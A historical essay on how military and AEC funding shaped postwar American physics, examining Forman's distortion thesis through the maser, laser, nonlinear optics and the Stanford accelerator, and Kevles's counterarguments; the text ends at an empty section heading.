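# Military patronage of postwar American physics and its effect on physicists' risk judgments

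## How the military came to pay for American physics

For at least a dozen years after the Second World War, university physicists in the United States got most of their research money from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built the country's nuclear weapons. Much of that money went to unclassified basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a device. This was patronage, meaning lasting support from a body that has its own reasons for wanting the work done.

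Historians have argued since the 1980s about the effects of military patronage on physics. Some say it steered the field toward problems the military cared about. A separate charge is that physicists who depended on defense money became slower to notice the dangers of weapons work, or less willing to talk about them. Both arguments start from the history of who paid for physics, which is fairly well documented.

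### Private money, then the war

In the 1930s the federal government hardly mattered to academic physics. Private foundations were the main source of research money, according to Weiner's *Physics Today and the spirit of the Forties*. A few of their grants were large. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to give $1.15 million toward a 184-inch cyclotron at Berkeley. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator, which drives charged particles to high energy so that physicists can see what happens when they hit atomic nuclei. Foundations liked cyclotrons partly because the machines also made radioactive tracers and offered new ways to do radiation therapy, so physicists already had patrons with purposes of their own. But most experimenters had very little money. Emanuel Piore recalls in *Physics funding* that they built their own apparatus with help from mechanics and glassblowers. Piore later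 became a senior research official in the Navy, and he tells the story of physics funding as an insider who thought it went well.

During the Second World War, the government set up an Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and federal agencies began signing research contracts with universities. MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar. The Army's Manhattan District built the atomic bomb, with the University of California managing its laboratory at Los Alamos. So many physicists left their departments for war work that by the middle of 1942 the universities had almost none free for anything else. Physicists under forty did much of this work, and they got used to big teams and big budgets.

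Physicists began planning for the postwar period before the war ended. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, dates the first plans for the postwar boom to 1943–45. At Harvard in late 1944, the physicist Edwin Kemble drew up a wish list that included new theorists, $30,000 a year to run the cyclotron, and a science center costing as much as $2 million. He told Harvard's president that "our future national safety" required far more study of the science behind engineering, and that universities could help best by doing pure science. Physicists as well as generals therefore made the national security case for physics, and Kemble was making it before the postwar military funding arrived.

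### Three new agencies and another war

It is hard to say why the government kept paying for physics after 1945. Piore wrote that nobody debated the policy openly and that hardly any documents explain it. But the services had money left over from wartime appropriations and senior officers who had worked with physicists and trusted them.

Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946. Weiner reports that by November 1948 it was spending $20 million a year on about 500 unclassified projects in the physical sciences, with nuclear physics getting the largest share. Physics Today's *Cold War science*, drawing on a book by the historian Audra Wolfe, says that half of ONR's research money went to nonmilitary research, and most of that went to universities.

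The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan District in 1947. Although it was formally a civilian agency, it made nuclear weapons, funded nuclear research, and judged how much radiation was safe.

The fully civilian funding agency came last. In 1945 Bush had called for a government foundation to support basic research, but Congress argued over how to run it and did not establish the National Science Foundation (NSF) until 1950. Its first director, Alan Waterman, came from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and brought some of its staff with him. The NSF's budgets stayed modest until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957.

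North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and within two years Congress quadrupled the defense budget, according to Holbrow's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*. Federal spending on research and development had already reached about $1 billion a year in the late 1940s, mainly through the Defense Department and the AEC, and according to Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*, the Korean War raised it permanently. The NSF estimated spending on applied research and development alone at $1.7 billion for 1954, as reported in Physics Today's *Federal Funds for Science* (1955).

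### Forman's figures, and whether the AEC belongs in them

The numbers that everyone in this debate cites come from a long 1987 article by the historian Paul Forman. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through them in a lecture. Forman counted what he could, including members of the American Physical Society, papers at its meetings, and research budgets. Funding for basic research in physics grew about 25-fold in the fifteen years starting just before the war. That is roughly 24 percent a year, or a doubling every three and a quarter years.

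According to Forman, defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the National Science Foundation had opened in between. He drew on these figures to argue that military money redirected physics itself.

"Defense agencies" here means the Department of Defense, its services and the AEC. Including the AEC more than doubles the defense share in one count from the period. In *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*, McMillen, the NSF's acting program director for physics, added up the federal money that went to unclassified basic research in physics departments in the year ending June 1953. The total was $17.1 million, of which the AEC gave 55 percent, ONR 27 percent, the Air Force 7 percent, the Army 4 percent and other federal sources 7 percent. The defense share is therefore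 93 percent if the AEC is counted as a defense agency and 38 percent if it is not. The higher figure is close to Forman's, given that McMillen left out classified work and called the data uncertain.

The famous percentages therefore depend on how one agency is classified. There is a real case against Forman's choice, since the AEC was civilian by law and a particle accelerator is not a weapon. But the AEC's own reasons for building accelerators had a lot to do with war. In 1948 its panel of senior scientists, the General Advisory Committee, said that science needed only one accelerator in the billion-volt class. The AEC built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale, according to lecture slides in Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*. An AEC memo of July 1951 proposed a formula. If N nuclear physicists were able and eager to use accelerators, and five made an effective team, the agency should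 build N/5 machines, or two a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly as it was. This formula would be no use to a planner who cared only about new particles, but it makes sense as a way to keep a trained workforce on hand for an emergency.

Forman's way of counting therefore seems right for measuring dependence on the weapons establishment, but it doesn't imply that anything close to 98 percent of physicists were working on military problems.

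### What dependence consisted of

The military usually funded research through contracts between an agency and a university. The Army, Navy and Air Force often pooled their money, as they did at MIT, Columbia and Harvard. Edward Purcell of Harvard detected neutral hydrogen in space under one such contract, work far removed from weapons. Piore says the universities were comfortable with the services' representatives, most of whom had technical training and wanted the research to succeed.

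Accelerators made departments more dependent on their funders than small contracts did. By McMillen's figures, the big accelerator programs took more than half of the $17.1 million, and the largest departments got 72 percent of the total. That total was about fifteen times the Rockefeller grant of 1940, and it came every year. A department organized around a large machine could not go back to relying on a foundation to pay its bills.

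Defense Department funding of campus research also paid for the education of nearly all physics graduate students from the war until about 1970, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). The annual number of new physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951; at the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken eighteen years. By the mid-1950s, American universities were producing as many physics doctorates every two years as the country had produced from 1861 to 1929. The number of institutions granting the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

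Officials were open about the military purpose of training more physicists. In 1950 Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), described scientific manpower as a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile and ration. The policy worked by its own standard. Three quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support in 1953 took AEC jobs. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships in its first four years.

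The boom ended around 1970, when Defense Department auditors began to doubt that campus research had been worth its cost, students protested against the Pentagon's presence, and graduate students lost their draft deferments. Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and fell 47 percent by 1980, compared with 8 percent for all fields combined. At a physics placement service in 1971, 1,053 job seekers competed for 53 jobs. Because several causes coincided, the decline does not isolate the effect of defense funding, but the field that had grown fastest on that money also declined the most.

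Physicists also took defense money and defense work as individuals. Starting in 1948, the services and other agencies sponsored "summer studies," in which a few dozen scientists, mostly physicists, spent two or three months on a single large problem such as air defense or antisubmarine warfare. Holbrow lists ten major ones by 1957. One led to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and another to a chain of radar stations across the Arctic. Holbrow says the physicists welcomed the company and the sense of purpose as well as the extra salary. Purcell wrote of one study that even a small part in it was worth more than a big contribution to anything else he could think of. Other physicists consulted through the year. The historian Benjamin Wilson has shown that the founders of nonlinear optics, a field that grew out of a scheme to shoot down missiles with lasers, moved easily between open research at their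 universities and secret work for contractors such as the Rand Corporation.

Advisory seats brought physicists more influence than income. The engineer Guy Stever (2002) recalls in *In War and Peace* that the Air Force created a Scientific Advisory Board soon after the war. A Science Advisory Committee with access to the White House followed in 1951, and after Sputnik Eisenhower turned it into the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Piore describes a PSAC meeting in Puerto Rico that produced two recommendations, to open talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear tests and to build an electron accelerator of about twenty billion volts. Eisenhower approved both. The meeting shows how mixed the advisers' role was, since they urged restraint on weapons while requesting a very expensive machine for their own field.

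All secret work required a security clearance, official permission to see classified information. The government could revoke a clearance, and in 1954 it revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's, even though he had directed Los Alamos during the war.

The Yale physicists Phelps and Pollard wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* (1956) that American physicists had spent a high proportion of their working hours over the previous fifteen years on things related in some way to national security.

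### Agenda, belief and speech

This evidence shows that physicists depended on defense agencies, but not that the dependence changed them. People who argue that it did often treat three different claims as one.

One claim is that military money changed the research agenda, the set of problems and methods a field chooses to work on. Nuclear physics received 64 percent of the federal money in McMillen's survey, and 69 percent in the largest departments. But McMillen presumed that this split reflected what physicists wanted to study, and that may well be true. Nuclear physics was the exciting field in 1944, when Kemble was making lists. To show that the money redirected physics, one would have to know what physicists would have done with equal funds from another source, which nobody tested.

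A second claim concerns risk judgment, a person's own estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. Budget figures are very little help in assessing this claim, and individual cases are hard to interpret. After Sputnik, the physicist Hans Bethe told journalists and radio audiences that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. His handwritten notes, which Kaiser found in the archives, show that he did not know where the number came from. The original study included pages of warnings, and its tables gave the United States a two-to-one lead in physics degrees. The scare was very good for physics budgets, and perhaps Bethe did not think the number worth checking because he had an interest in the conclusion. But newspapers and the CIA, which did not stand to gain physics funding, also repeated it.

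The remaining claim is about what physicists were willing or able to say in public, which can differ completely from what they believed. In 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, thought such a weapon immoral. Few scientists were closer to the center of the patronage system than these advisers, yet they still had doubts. The public did not hear those doubts because, as Holbrow explains, secrecy laws kept the scientists who knew most about the weapon from making their case to voters or even to Congress.

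Physicists also kept silent for reasons other than the law. Some historians point to the loyalty investigations of the period. *Arms and the Man*, a Cold War essay in the American left-wing magazine *Dissent*, offered a more mundane explanation: nobody bribed scientists to do weapons research, but their laboratories had come to depend on defense funds, and a large group that refused military work would have had to leave science altogether. If that is right, a physicist could think the weapons program reckless but keep quiet and go on working, and Forman's percentages would be the same.

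## Forman's case that military money redirected physics

Most historians who write about military money and physics either build on Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* or argue with it. Quantum electronics is the field that produced the maser and the laser. In *An international conference on quantum electronics*, Rowe (1960), of the Office of Naval Research, loosely defined it as the overlap between electronics and physics that deals with resonances, the frequencies at which atoms, molecules and nuclei respond most strongly to radiation. Forman wanted to know why so many American physicists were working in this field by 1960, and he thought the reason was national security.

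Forman wrote that physicists under military sponsorship had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by rather than using American society." Wang quotes both phrases in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* and contrasts them with the historian Daniel Kevles's view that most physicists welcomed the arrangement. Forman is better known for his thesis about quantum mechanics in Weimar Germany. In a passage quoted in *Between understanding and control* (2023), he argued that German physicists turned against causality after 1918 mainly to suit the values of the intellectual world around them.

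### How the argument runs

The 1987 argument has four parts:

1. Defense agencies paid for nearly all academic physics research after the war.
2. Those agencies had technical wants of their own, such as better radar.
3. Physicists moved toward devices and techniques that served those wants, even in fields with no secrecy.
4. Physicists went on believing that they chose their problems freely.

The amount of military money matters here mainly because it grew so fast. Most of the jobs, machines and projects of the mid-1950s had not existed before the war. An agency could therefore change the balance of the field just by deciding which laboratories would grow, without persuading any established physicist to switch problems.

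In *Convergence in Cold War Physics*, da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2019) summarize Forman as saying that wartime habits and military funding together helped determine which questions physicists considered important and achievable. This influence extended to unclassified fields, where an open research project was often the visible part of a larger defense project that used the same equipment in the same laboratory.

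Forman called the result "gadgeteering." A gadgeteering physicist sets out to build a device, such as an atomic clock, and learns about nature along the way. This changes what counts as a good problem, although a gadget can also lead to a lot of basic physics.

Forman's claim about belief is the hardest to prove, but Wang's history of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center offers a good example. In April 1957 Stanford physicists asked three federal agencies to pay for a two-mile-long electron accelerator, which they estimated would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Their proposal gave almost no reason for the public to pay apart from the machine's value to high energy physics, and Wang infers that they took government support for granted. The AEC could not, because it had to defend its budget before Congress. Under its chairman Lewis Strauss, it always justified such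 spending by the Cold War. Because the AEC made the military case, the physicists could talk sincerely about pure science.

But the Stanford physicists also got their accelerator, so it is a bit odd to say they were used. The charge makes sense only if autonomy means more than getting what you ask for. Suppose a physicist wants to study molecules with microwaves, and a Navy contract pays for exactly that. The physicist feels free, and in one sense is. But if the wish came from wartime radar work, surplus radar equipment and colleagues with the same background, then the military helped create the wish as well as funding the research. Forman was looking for this kind of influence, and the maser is the best case in which to look for it.

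### The maser

Late in the war the armed services developed radar at a wavelength of 1.25 centimeters. It was a poor choice, because water vapor in the air absorbs radiation of about that wavelength. But this absorption attracted spectroscopists, who study molecules by the wavelengths they absorb. Ammonia also absorbs strongly in the same region. After the war American physicists could easily get these radar transmitters, which had far more power than a spectroscope needs, and microwave spectroscopy grew quickly. Forman considered it the leading example of a field that radar had created.

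Charles Townes worked on radar at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war and moved to Columbia University in 1948. Columbia's Radiation Laboratory depended on pooled money from the three armed services, and Townes was its executive director from 1950 to 1952, according to the American Institute of Physics's record of his career. By then everyone in the field wanted shorter waves, in the millimeter range, where vacuum tubes worked poorly. The military wanted them for lighter radars and guided missiles, and for short-range communications that would be hard for an enemy to overhear, while spectroscopists wanted them because many important molecules absorb at those wavelengths.

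In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Townes recalled wanting shorter waves for a scientific reason, to study more molecules, and in the same breath mentioned a Navy-sponsored committee on the problem. Townes was in Washington for that committee in the spring of 1951 when he thought of the maser while on a park bench.

An ammonia molecule can be in a higher or lower energy state. Radiation of the right frequency can lift a molecule from the lower state to the higher one, which takes energy from the wave. The same radiation can also push a molecule from the higher state to the lower one, and the molecule then gives off radiation in step with the wave that struck it. Einstein described this "stimulated emission" in 1917 in the course of purely theoretical research, as Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* recounts. In an ordinary gas, slightly more molecules are in the lower state,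 so absorption exceeds stimulated emission. Townes proposed to send a beam of ammonia through an electric field that removed the low-energy molecules, and to pass the rest into a metal cavity tuned to the right frequency. Every molecule that dropped to the lower state would strengthen the wave, and the stronger wave would make more molecules drop. If the beam supplied energy faster than the cavity lost it, the wave would sustain itself. The name "maser" stands for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation.

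The maser took three years to build. Townes's student James Gordon and a postdoctoral fellow, Herbert Zeiger, began assembling it in 1952. In 1953 the group changed its aim from a generator to a spectrometer and amplifier, so that Gordon could earn a doctorate even if the device never oscillated. The physicists I. I. Rabi and Polykarp Kusch pressed Townes to give up because the project was expensive and seemed unlikely to succeed. Townes carried on, and in April 1954 Gordon burst into a seminar to announce that the maser worked.

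The military supplied the money and the apparatus, and its interest in millimeter waves made Townes's problem more urgent than the study of molecules alone would have. But spectroscopists had their own reason to want the same waves, the physics was decades old, and the pressure to stop came from fellow physicists rather than from officers. The first maser also did not give the military what it had originally wanted. Townes had set out to make waves of 5 millimeters, but the device ran at 1.25 centimeters, a wavelength that radar tubes could already produce.

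The history of the maser strengthens Forman's case, because scientific curiosity alone did not produce one in the 1930s. Physicists already had the theory of stimulated emission and knew how to make molecular beams. In the Soviet Union, Fabrikant even discussed using stimulated emission to generate radiation, but could not make it work. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov conclude that the maser became possible only after the war, because of radar technology, military money and the experience physicists had gained on large military projects.

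### The Soviet maser

Two physicists in Moscow, Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov, came up with the same device without knowing about Townes's project. When Prokhorov presented the theory at a conference in England in 1955, Townes told the audience that Columbia already had one running.

Prokhorov had also come out of radar-related research, and had done classified work on a new way to generate short microwaves. About a third of his laboratory's research from 1952 was secret. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had opposite politics but similar military demands, arrived at the maser within about a year of each other, as one would expect if military demand was steering the field. This is about as close as the history of the maser comes to an experiment, but the result is mixed because there was no third country with good physicists and no military interest in microwaves to compare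 them with.

The Soviet case also bears on whether gadgeteering weakened physicists' understanding. The Americans had a working maser but did not fully understand it. Gordon calculated that its spectral line, the narrow band of frequencies it responds to, should be 4 kilohertz wide, but the observed width was 6 to 8. The Soviets had not yet got their maser to work, but Basov saw what was missing from Gordon's calculation. When the radiation in the cavity is intense, it knocks molecules out of the excited state before they finish crossing, which broadens the line. Basov estimated a width of 7 kilohertz.

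This is weaker evidence for Forman than it seems, because Soviet physics was militarized too. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov trace the difference in how the two countries' physicists thought to a Russian school that had studied self-sustaining oscillations since before the war, and to the Soviets' weaker equipment. Military demand therefore explains why both countries sought new microwave sources much better than it explains how their physicists thought about them.

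### The laser

A laser does with light what a maser does with microwaves, and in this case the first suggestion came from the military. Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988) reports that early in 1957 a staff member of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research suggested to Townes and other senior Columbia physicists that they extend the maser to much shorter wavelengths. Physicists generally thought this would be very difficult because the power required seemed to rise with the frequency.

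Townes worked through the equations at the end of that summer and found that visible light would probably be easier than infrared. The next steps had little to do with the Air Force. Townes, a consultant to Bell Laboratories, worked out the design there with Arthur Schawlow, a staff physicist. Schawlow suggested putting the material between two small mirrors facing each other, so that only light traveling along the axis would build up. In July 1958 Townes asked the Air Force office for money to build a laser from potassium vapor, mentioning spectroscopy and the measurement of length as uses, and the money came quickly. While he and the office were negotiating, ONR asked him to organize a conference on the technological uses of such resonances. The organizers called it "Quantum Electronics," the name Forman later put in his title.

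Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had been thinking about lasers too. In his notebook of November 1957, he listed spectrometry, radar and communication among the possible uses, and speculated about heating heavy water until it fused. He took the idea to TRG, a small company that got most of its income from military contracts. TRG asked the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon office set up after Sputnik, for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons and had more money than it could easily spend, so it gave TRG $999,000 for a secret program.

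Neither of these projects produced the first laser. At Columbia, the potassium vapor darkened the glass and ate through the seals. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, using a ruby rod and company funds, despite an immediate supervisor's doubts. By the end of that year there were five kinds of laser, all from the company laboratories of Hughes, IBM, Bell and Varian.

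The military paid for two laser programs, and other people made the lasers. This could be read as refuting Forman, but military influence was in the background nearly everywhere. Hughes was a defense contractor, and Maiman had just designed a lightweight ruby maser for the Army's Signal Corps. The ruby in the first laser experiments was left over from maser work. Emanuel Piore, formerly chief scientist at ONR, headed IBM's research center, though its physicists wanted a laser mostly because they expected light to be useful in IBM's own technology. However, if a laser built on company money counts as a product of military patronage, it is difficult to think of one that wouldn't, and Forman's thesis becomes very hard to test.

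The military became intensely interested in what lasers could do once they existed. Major General August Schomburg, head of the Army Ordnance Missile Command, wrote in a 1962 letter that the laser might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons since the atomic bomb. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, quotes the letter as typical of the services' enthusiasm at the time, which he thinks led them to move from research to scaling up weapons too early.

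### Consultants and nonlinear optics

Benjamin Wilson's 2015 article *The Consultants* is about physicists who helped decide what the military should want. From 1959 to 1961, Townes was vice president and director of research at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. In the early 1960s, a small group of the institute's consultants, including Townes and Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, began to study whether lasers could destroy incoming missiles.

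To answer that, the consultants needed physics that barely existed. In ordinary optics a material responds in proportion to the light that hits it, so light of one color passing through glass comes out the same color. At the intensities a weapon would need, the response is no longer proportional. The light can change frequency or alter how the material bends it, and the air might distort a beam strong enough to damage a missile before it reached the target. Nonlinear optics is the study of these effects. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), the abstract of a lecture by Wilson, recounts that the consultants worked on them in classified meetings and also published in open journals, and that Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize for work in the field.

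A history published by Optica, the optics society, gives a less military account of how this started. In that account, Bloembergen formed a group at Harvard to work on nonlinear optics after seeing a preprint by Peter Franken, whose team had sent ruby laser light through quartz and detected a faint trace of light at twice the frequency. The two accounts are compatible. Franken's result was exciting enough to start a research program by itself, and the missile problem gave some of the same people another reason to care about very intense light.

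Wilson does not think the usual idea of patronage describes physicists like Townes well, and this affects Forman's thesis. To say that one side "used" the other implies that patron and client were separate. Townes directed research at a defense institute, sat on an Air Force advisory board and held a professorship at Columbia, all at the same time, so it is hard to say who was using whom.

### Whole universities, classrooms and oceans

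Historians have since looked for the same influence on a larger scale than laser research. Stuart Leslie's 1993 book *The Cold War and American Science* covers MIT and Stanford. The armed services enlarged existing contracts and set up new laboratories under university management, such as Lincoln Laboratory at MIT for air defense and the Applied Electronics Laboratory at Stanford for electronic countermeasures. Leslie compares the effect to how telegraph cables and steam power gave Victorian scientists their problems. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes his claim that "[i]n many disciplines, the military set the paradigm for postwar American science." Leslie uses "paradigm" to mean what scientists studied, what they built and where they went to work afterward. Even some of those at MIT who had gained most from military patronage came to worry that the needs of the national security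 state had determined the pattern of engineering education.

Leslie's book makes it much harder to treat the maser as a special case. But its evidence comes from MIT and Stanford, which had closer ties to the military than almost any other universities, and much of it concerns engineering, which serves outside customers in any era. A historian who studied a smaller department with a couple of modest ONR contracts might find less redirection.

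David Kaiser argues that the boom in physics training changed how quantum mechanics was taught, an effect unrelated to anything the military wanted to build. The boom, described earlier, continued after Sputnik. Physics doctorates rose from about 500 in 1960 to some 1,600 in 1970, faster than in any other field, according to Optica. Kaiser (2020), in *Physics in the 20th Century*, moves from the budgets to the "manpower" bubble and then to the training of students in quantum mechanics. Before the war, a professor with a small class could spend time on what quantum theory means, for instance whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. This was impractical with a large class because discussion takes time and essays are slow to grade, whereas a hundred students can all calculate the energy levels of an atom. According to Kaiser, as enrollments grew, instructors and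 textbook writers dropped the philosophical questions and drilled students in calculation, an attitude physicists call "shut up and calculate."

These questions had substance, though a generation of physicists had learned to regard them as a waste of time. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on how closely the results of measurements on two distant particles can agree if each particle carries its own definite properties and nothing travels between them faster than light. Quantum theory predicts violations of the limit, and experiments found them. The subject fully returned to the mainstream. As *Between understanding and control* notes, work on the violation of Bell's inequalities earned a Nobel Prize, in 2022.

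Kaiser's finding is some of the best evidence that the money changed how physicists thought, but it is weaker evidence that the military source of the money mattered. A civilian agency that filled classrooms just as fast would presumably have had the same effect on teaching, though probably none would have wanted so many physicists.

Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) examines what went unstudied when the military funded oceanography, a neighboring science. After the war, the Navy needed to know how sound travels through deep water so that it could find submarines. It paid oceanographers generously, and they learned a great deal about the sea floor and about the temperature layers and currents that affect sound. They learned much less about the ocean as a habitat, because that knowledge did not help anyone hunt submarines. Oreskes accepts that the Navy made important discoveries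 possible, but argues that its money also created lasting areas of ignorance.

Ignorance is hard to document, since a study that nobody proposed leaves no record. It is easier to document in oceanography, where rival sponsors had obvious reasons to care about other subjects, such as fisheries. In physics it is less clear what the neglected subjects would have been. The meaning of quantum theory is one candidate. Gravity is a poor candidate, because military agencies helped pay for Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which began testing theories of gravity in the late 1950s, although the agencies had little use for the work. Dicke and two colleagues published a proposal to test gravity by precise satellite tracking in *IRE Transactions on Military Electronics*. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) suggests that the agencies found such research cheap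 and harmless, and liked to stay in touch with people whose advice they might want later. Forman's thesis therefore has to allow for cases in which military patrons let physicists do what they liked.

### What follows for judgments of danger

Forman argues that military money changed which problems American physicists worked on and what they counted as an achievement. There is good evidence of this for whole fields. Microwave spectroscopy and quantum electronics would have been much smaller without radar and the armed services, and military money affected entire departments at MIT and Stanford. The evidence is weaker for individual physicists, who often had scientific reasons for wanting what the military wanted. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the results were false, and masers, which are based on this physics, do work.

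Forman does not directly address whether physicists underestimated the dangers of weapons, but his argument gives a reason to suspect that they did. If physicists could be sincerely wrong about why they were working on a problem, they could perhaps be sincerely wrong about the risks of the work too, because in both cases the comfortable belief also kept the laboratory open. This is only an analogy, however, since someone can overestimate their own independence and still judge the dangers of nuclear war soberly.

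A patron's agenda can also lead to danger without anyone being biased. People can judge a risk well only if somebody has studied it, so if a patron does not pay for research into a hazard, even an honest scientist will have little to go on. Oreskes's account of oceanography suggests that this can happen without anyone suppressing anything. It is also easier to check than self-deception, because one can look at who funded the measurements.

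The later history of laser weapons provides at least one test of the suspicion about bias. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, and lasers were among the proposed weapons. The American Physical Society asked Bloembergen to lead an independent study of whether such beam weapons could work. According to *Light and Shadow*, most members of the group worked or consulted for organizations that the program funded. They concluded in their 1987 report that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to find out whether the weapons could be effective. If dependence on funding simply made physicists favor the programs that supported them, the report should have been encouraging.

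## Kevles and other critics of Forman

The historian Daniel Kevles answered Forman in his 1990 article *Cold War and Hot Physics*. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but argued that physics flourished and became more diverse under them. Particle physics grew, and so did fields close to military technology, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics.

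Money for basic research was growing so fast that a department could hire a microwave group and keep everyone it already had. Work on masers therefore didn't have to draw physicists away from other fields, as it would have if their number had been fixed. On this view, the military mostly added physics, so Forman needs to name something that it displaced.

Physicists also had a large say in how the agencies spent the money. Kevles calls the quarter century after the war a golden era for academic scientists in his 1995 essay *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*. The Defense Department listened to leading scientists about what was worth studying, and it gave grants to the people and universities with the best reputations. Vannevar Bush had wanted a civilian foundation to support science in this way. In Kevles's view, Bush's system mostly came about, but the military paid for it.

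Most physicists liked the arrangement. An essay in the magazine The Point argues on similar grounds against describing the period as a Faust story, in which scientists sell their souls for knowledge and power. Some military problems were interesting in themselves. A physicist who studied how warheads reenter the atmosphere could learn about the ionized gas that forms around them. The Pentagon also paid for many other physicists' projects that had no obvious military use, in case they proved useful.

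### A machine the military did not need

Forman thinks physicists mistook the military's wishes for their own, so he expects them to have been contented, and their contentment does not settle whether he is right. A better test is a case in which physicists wanted something expensive that the military had little use for, such as the accelerator that Stanford physicists proposed in April 1957 at an estimated cost of $78 million. Wang has traced the proposal's history through the archives.

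Much of the trouble was over which agency would pay. ONR had sponsored Stanford's four earlier linear accelerators, and the physicists privately preferred it because it tended to leave universities alone. But by the mid-1950s the AEC dominated high energy physics, and it put new accelerators only at its own laboratories. A group of Midwestern universities was lobbying for a rival machine. In January 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) proposed that the Defense Department, the AEC and the National Science Foundation share the cost. The Defense Department approved $3 million and asked the other two to match it, but the AEC refused to take part.

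A panel under Emanuel Piore then examined the physics. I. I. Rabi thought the machine far too big. Hans Bethe said that nobody knew of anything interesting to study above 7 billion electron volts. Stanford wanted to start at 15 and be able to expand to 45. The Stanford physicists conceded that they had no specific reason for 45, but argued that physicists had often used their instruments in ways nobody had foreseen. In November 1958 the panel recommended starting at 10. Wang points out that the Stanford group made its case to the panel without any Cold War rhetoric.

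Supporters of the Stanford linear accelerator often appealed to Cold War rivalry. Eisenhower publicly endorsed the project in May 1959, but in March 1960 his budget director wanted to leave it out of the next budget. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, replied that national prestige was at stake in the competition with the Soviet Union, and the project survived. The AEC became the sponsor, partly because the Pentagon's research director did not think the Pentagon should be the main supporter of science. Congress delayed the project for two years after Eisenhower's endorsement. Republicans said the Democrats wanted to deny Richard Nixon a groundbreaking ceremony during the 1960 campaign. Congress authorized the accelerator in September 1961, at $114 million, and it produced its first beam in May 1966. Experimenters used it to find strong evidence for quarks and to discover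 the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron.

Wang cautiously sides with Kevles, who thought that physicists and the state depended on each other, and the evidence favors this view. The serious obstacles to the plan were other physicists, budget officials and party politics, while military usefulness played a small part. Eugene Wigner of Princeton even attacked the plan, arguing that it would draw young scientists away from military research. If the military had been deciding what physicists worked on, his objection should have carried more weight than it did.

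Forman's defenders can reply that the decision came after Sputnik, when federal money for basic research at universities rose from $127 million in 1958 to $564 million in 1964. Wang thinks scientists then felt less dependent on the military than in the years Forman mostly wrote about. The accelerator also ran on microwave technology, and Piore's panel mentioned the military's interest in that technology. Forman's defenders can also argue that prestige was itself a government purpose. Kennedy's budget director complained that high energy physics was out of balance with other sciences, which is roughly what one would expect if the government was paying for a contest with the Soviet Union.

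John McCone, the AEC's chairman from 1958, was the Eisenhower administration's main opponent of a nuclear test ban. Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the Stanford accelerator project, was one of the ban's principal advocates on PSAC. McCone resented scientists' influence in government, and Wang believes that the disagreement over the ban affected his dealings with Stanford. Panofsky still got the accelerator, but a physicist who watched this happen could reasonably conclude that opinions about weapons might delay a project unrelated to them.

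### Whether physics has a natural course

Forman wrote of the "distorting" effects of military money, a word that historians still fight over, as Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, reports. Kevles's side has an objection to the word that does not depend on the details of any one field:

1. To say that military money distorted physics is to say that physics left the course it would otherwise have taken.
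2. With no patron at all, physics after 1945 would have had no big accelerators and far fewer physicists, and nobody thinks of that as its proper course.
3. Any other patron would have had purposes of its own.
4. So there is no undistorted physics to compare the real one with, and the charge of distortion has no clear meaning.

Civilian patrons also had practical aims for the research they supported. Foundations before the war liked cyclotrons partly for their medical uses. During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia began drafting a plan for federal research that would serve small business, pollution control and rural electrification, and spread at least part of the money around the country. According to Kevles, Bush wrote his own plan partly to head Kilgore off. Physics under Kilgore's plan would have looked quite different, but it is hard to see why it would have been more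 natural than physics under military patronage.

But the conclusion is too strong. The Soviet government suppressed Mendelian genetics from 1948 to 1965, and almost everyone would say that this distorted Soviet biology, even though biology has no natural course either. A defender of Kevles could answer that Soviet officials imposed false beliefs about heredity, so the distortion can be measured against the truth. This is fair and narrows the charge against the American military, since nobody accuses it of imposing false physics. But it does not cover neglect, because every result in a field can be true while the field ignores a subject that people badly need to know about.

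Forman could also drop the word "distortion." The claim that physics would have been different under an equally generous civilian patron compares it with one particular alternative, so it doesn't assume that physics has a natural course. Since that alternative never happened, historians have to rely on partial substitutes for the comparison.

### Gravitation and its odd patrons

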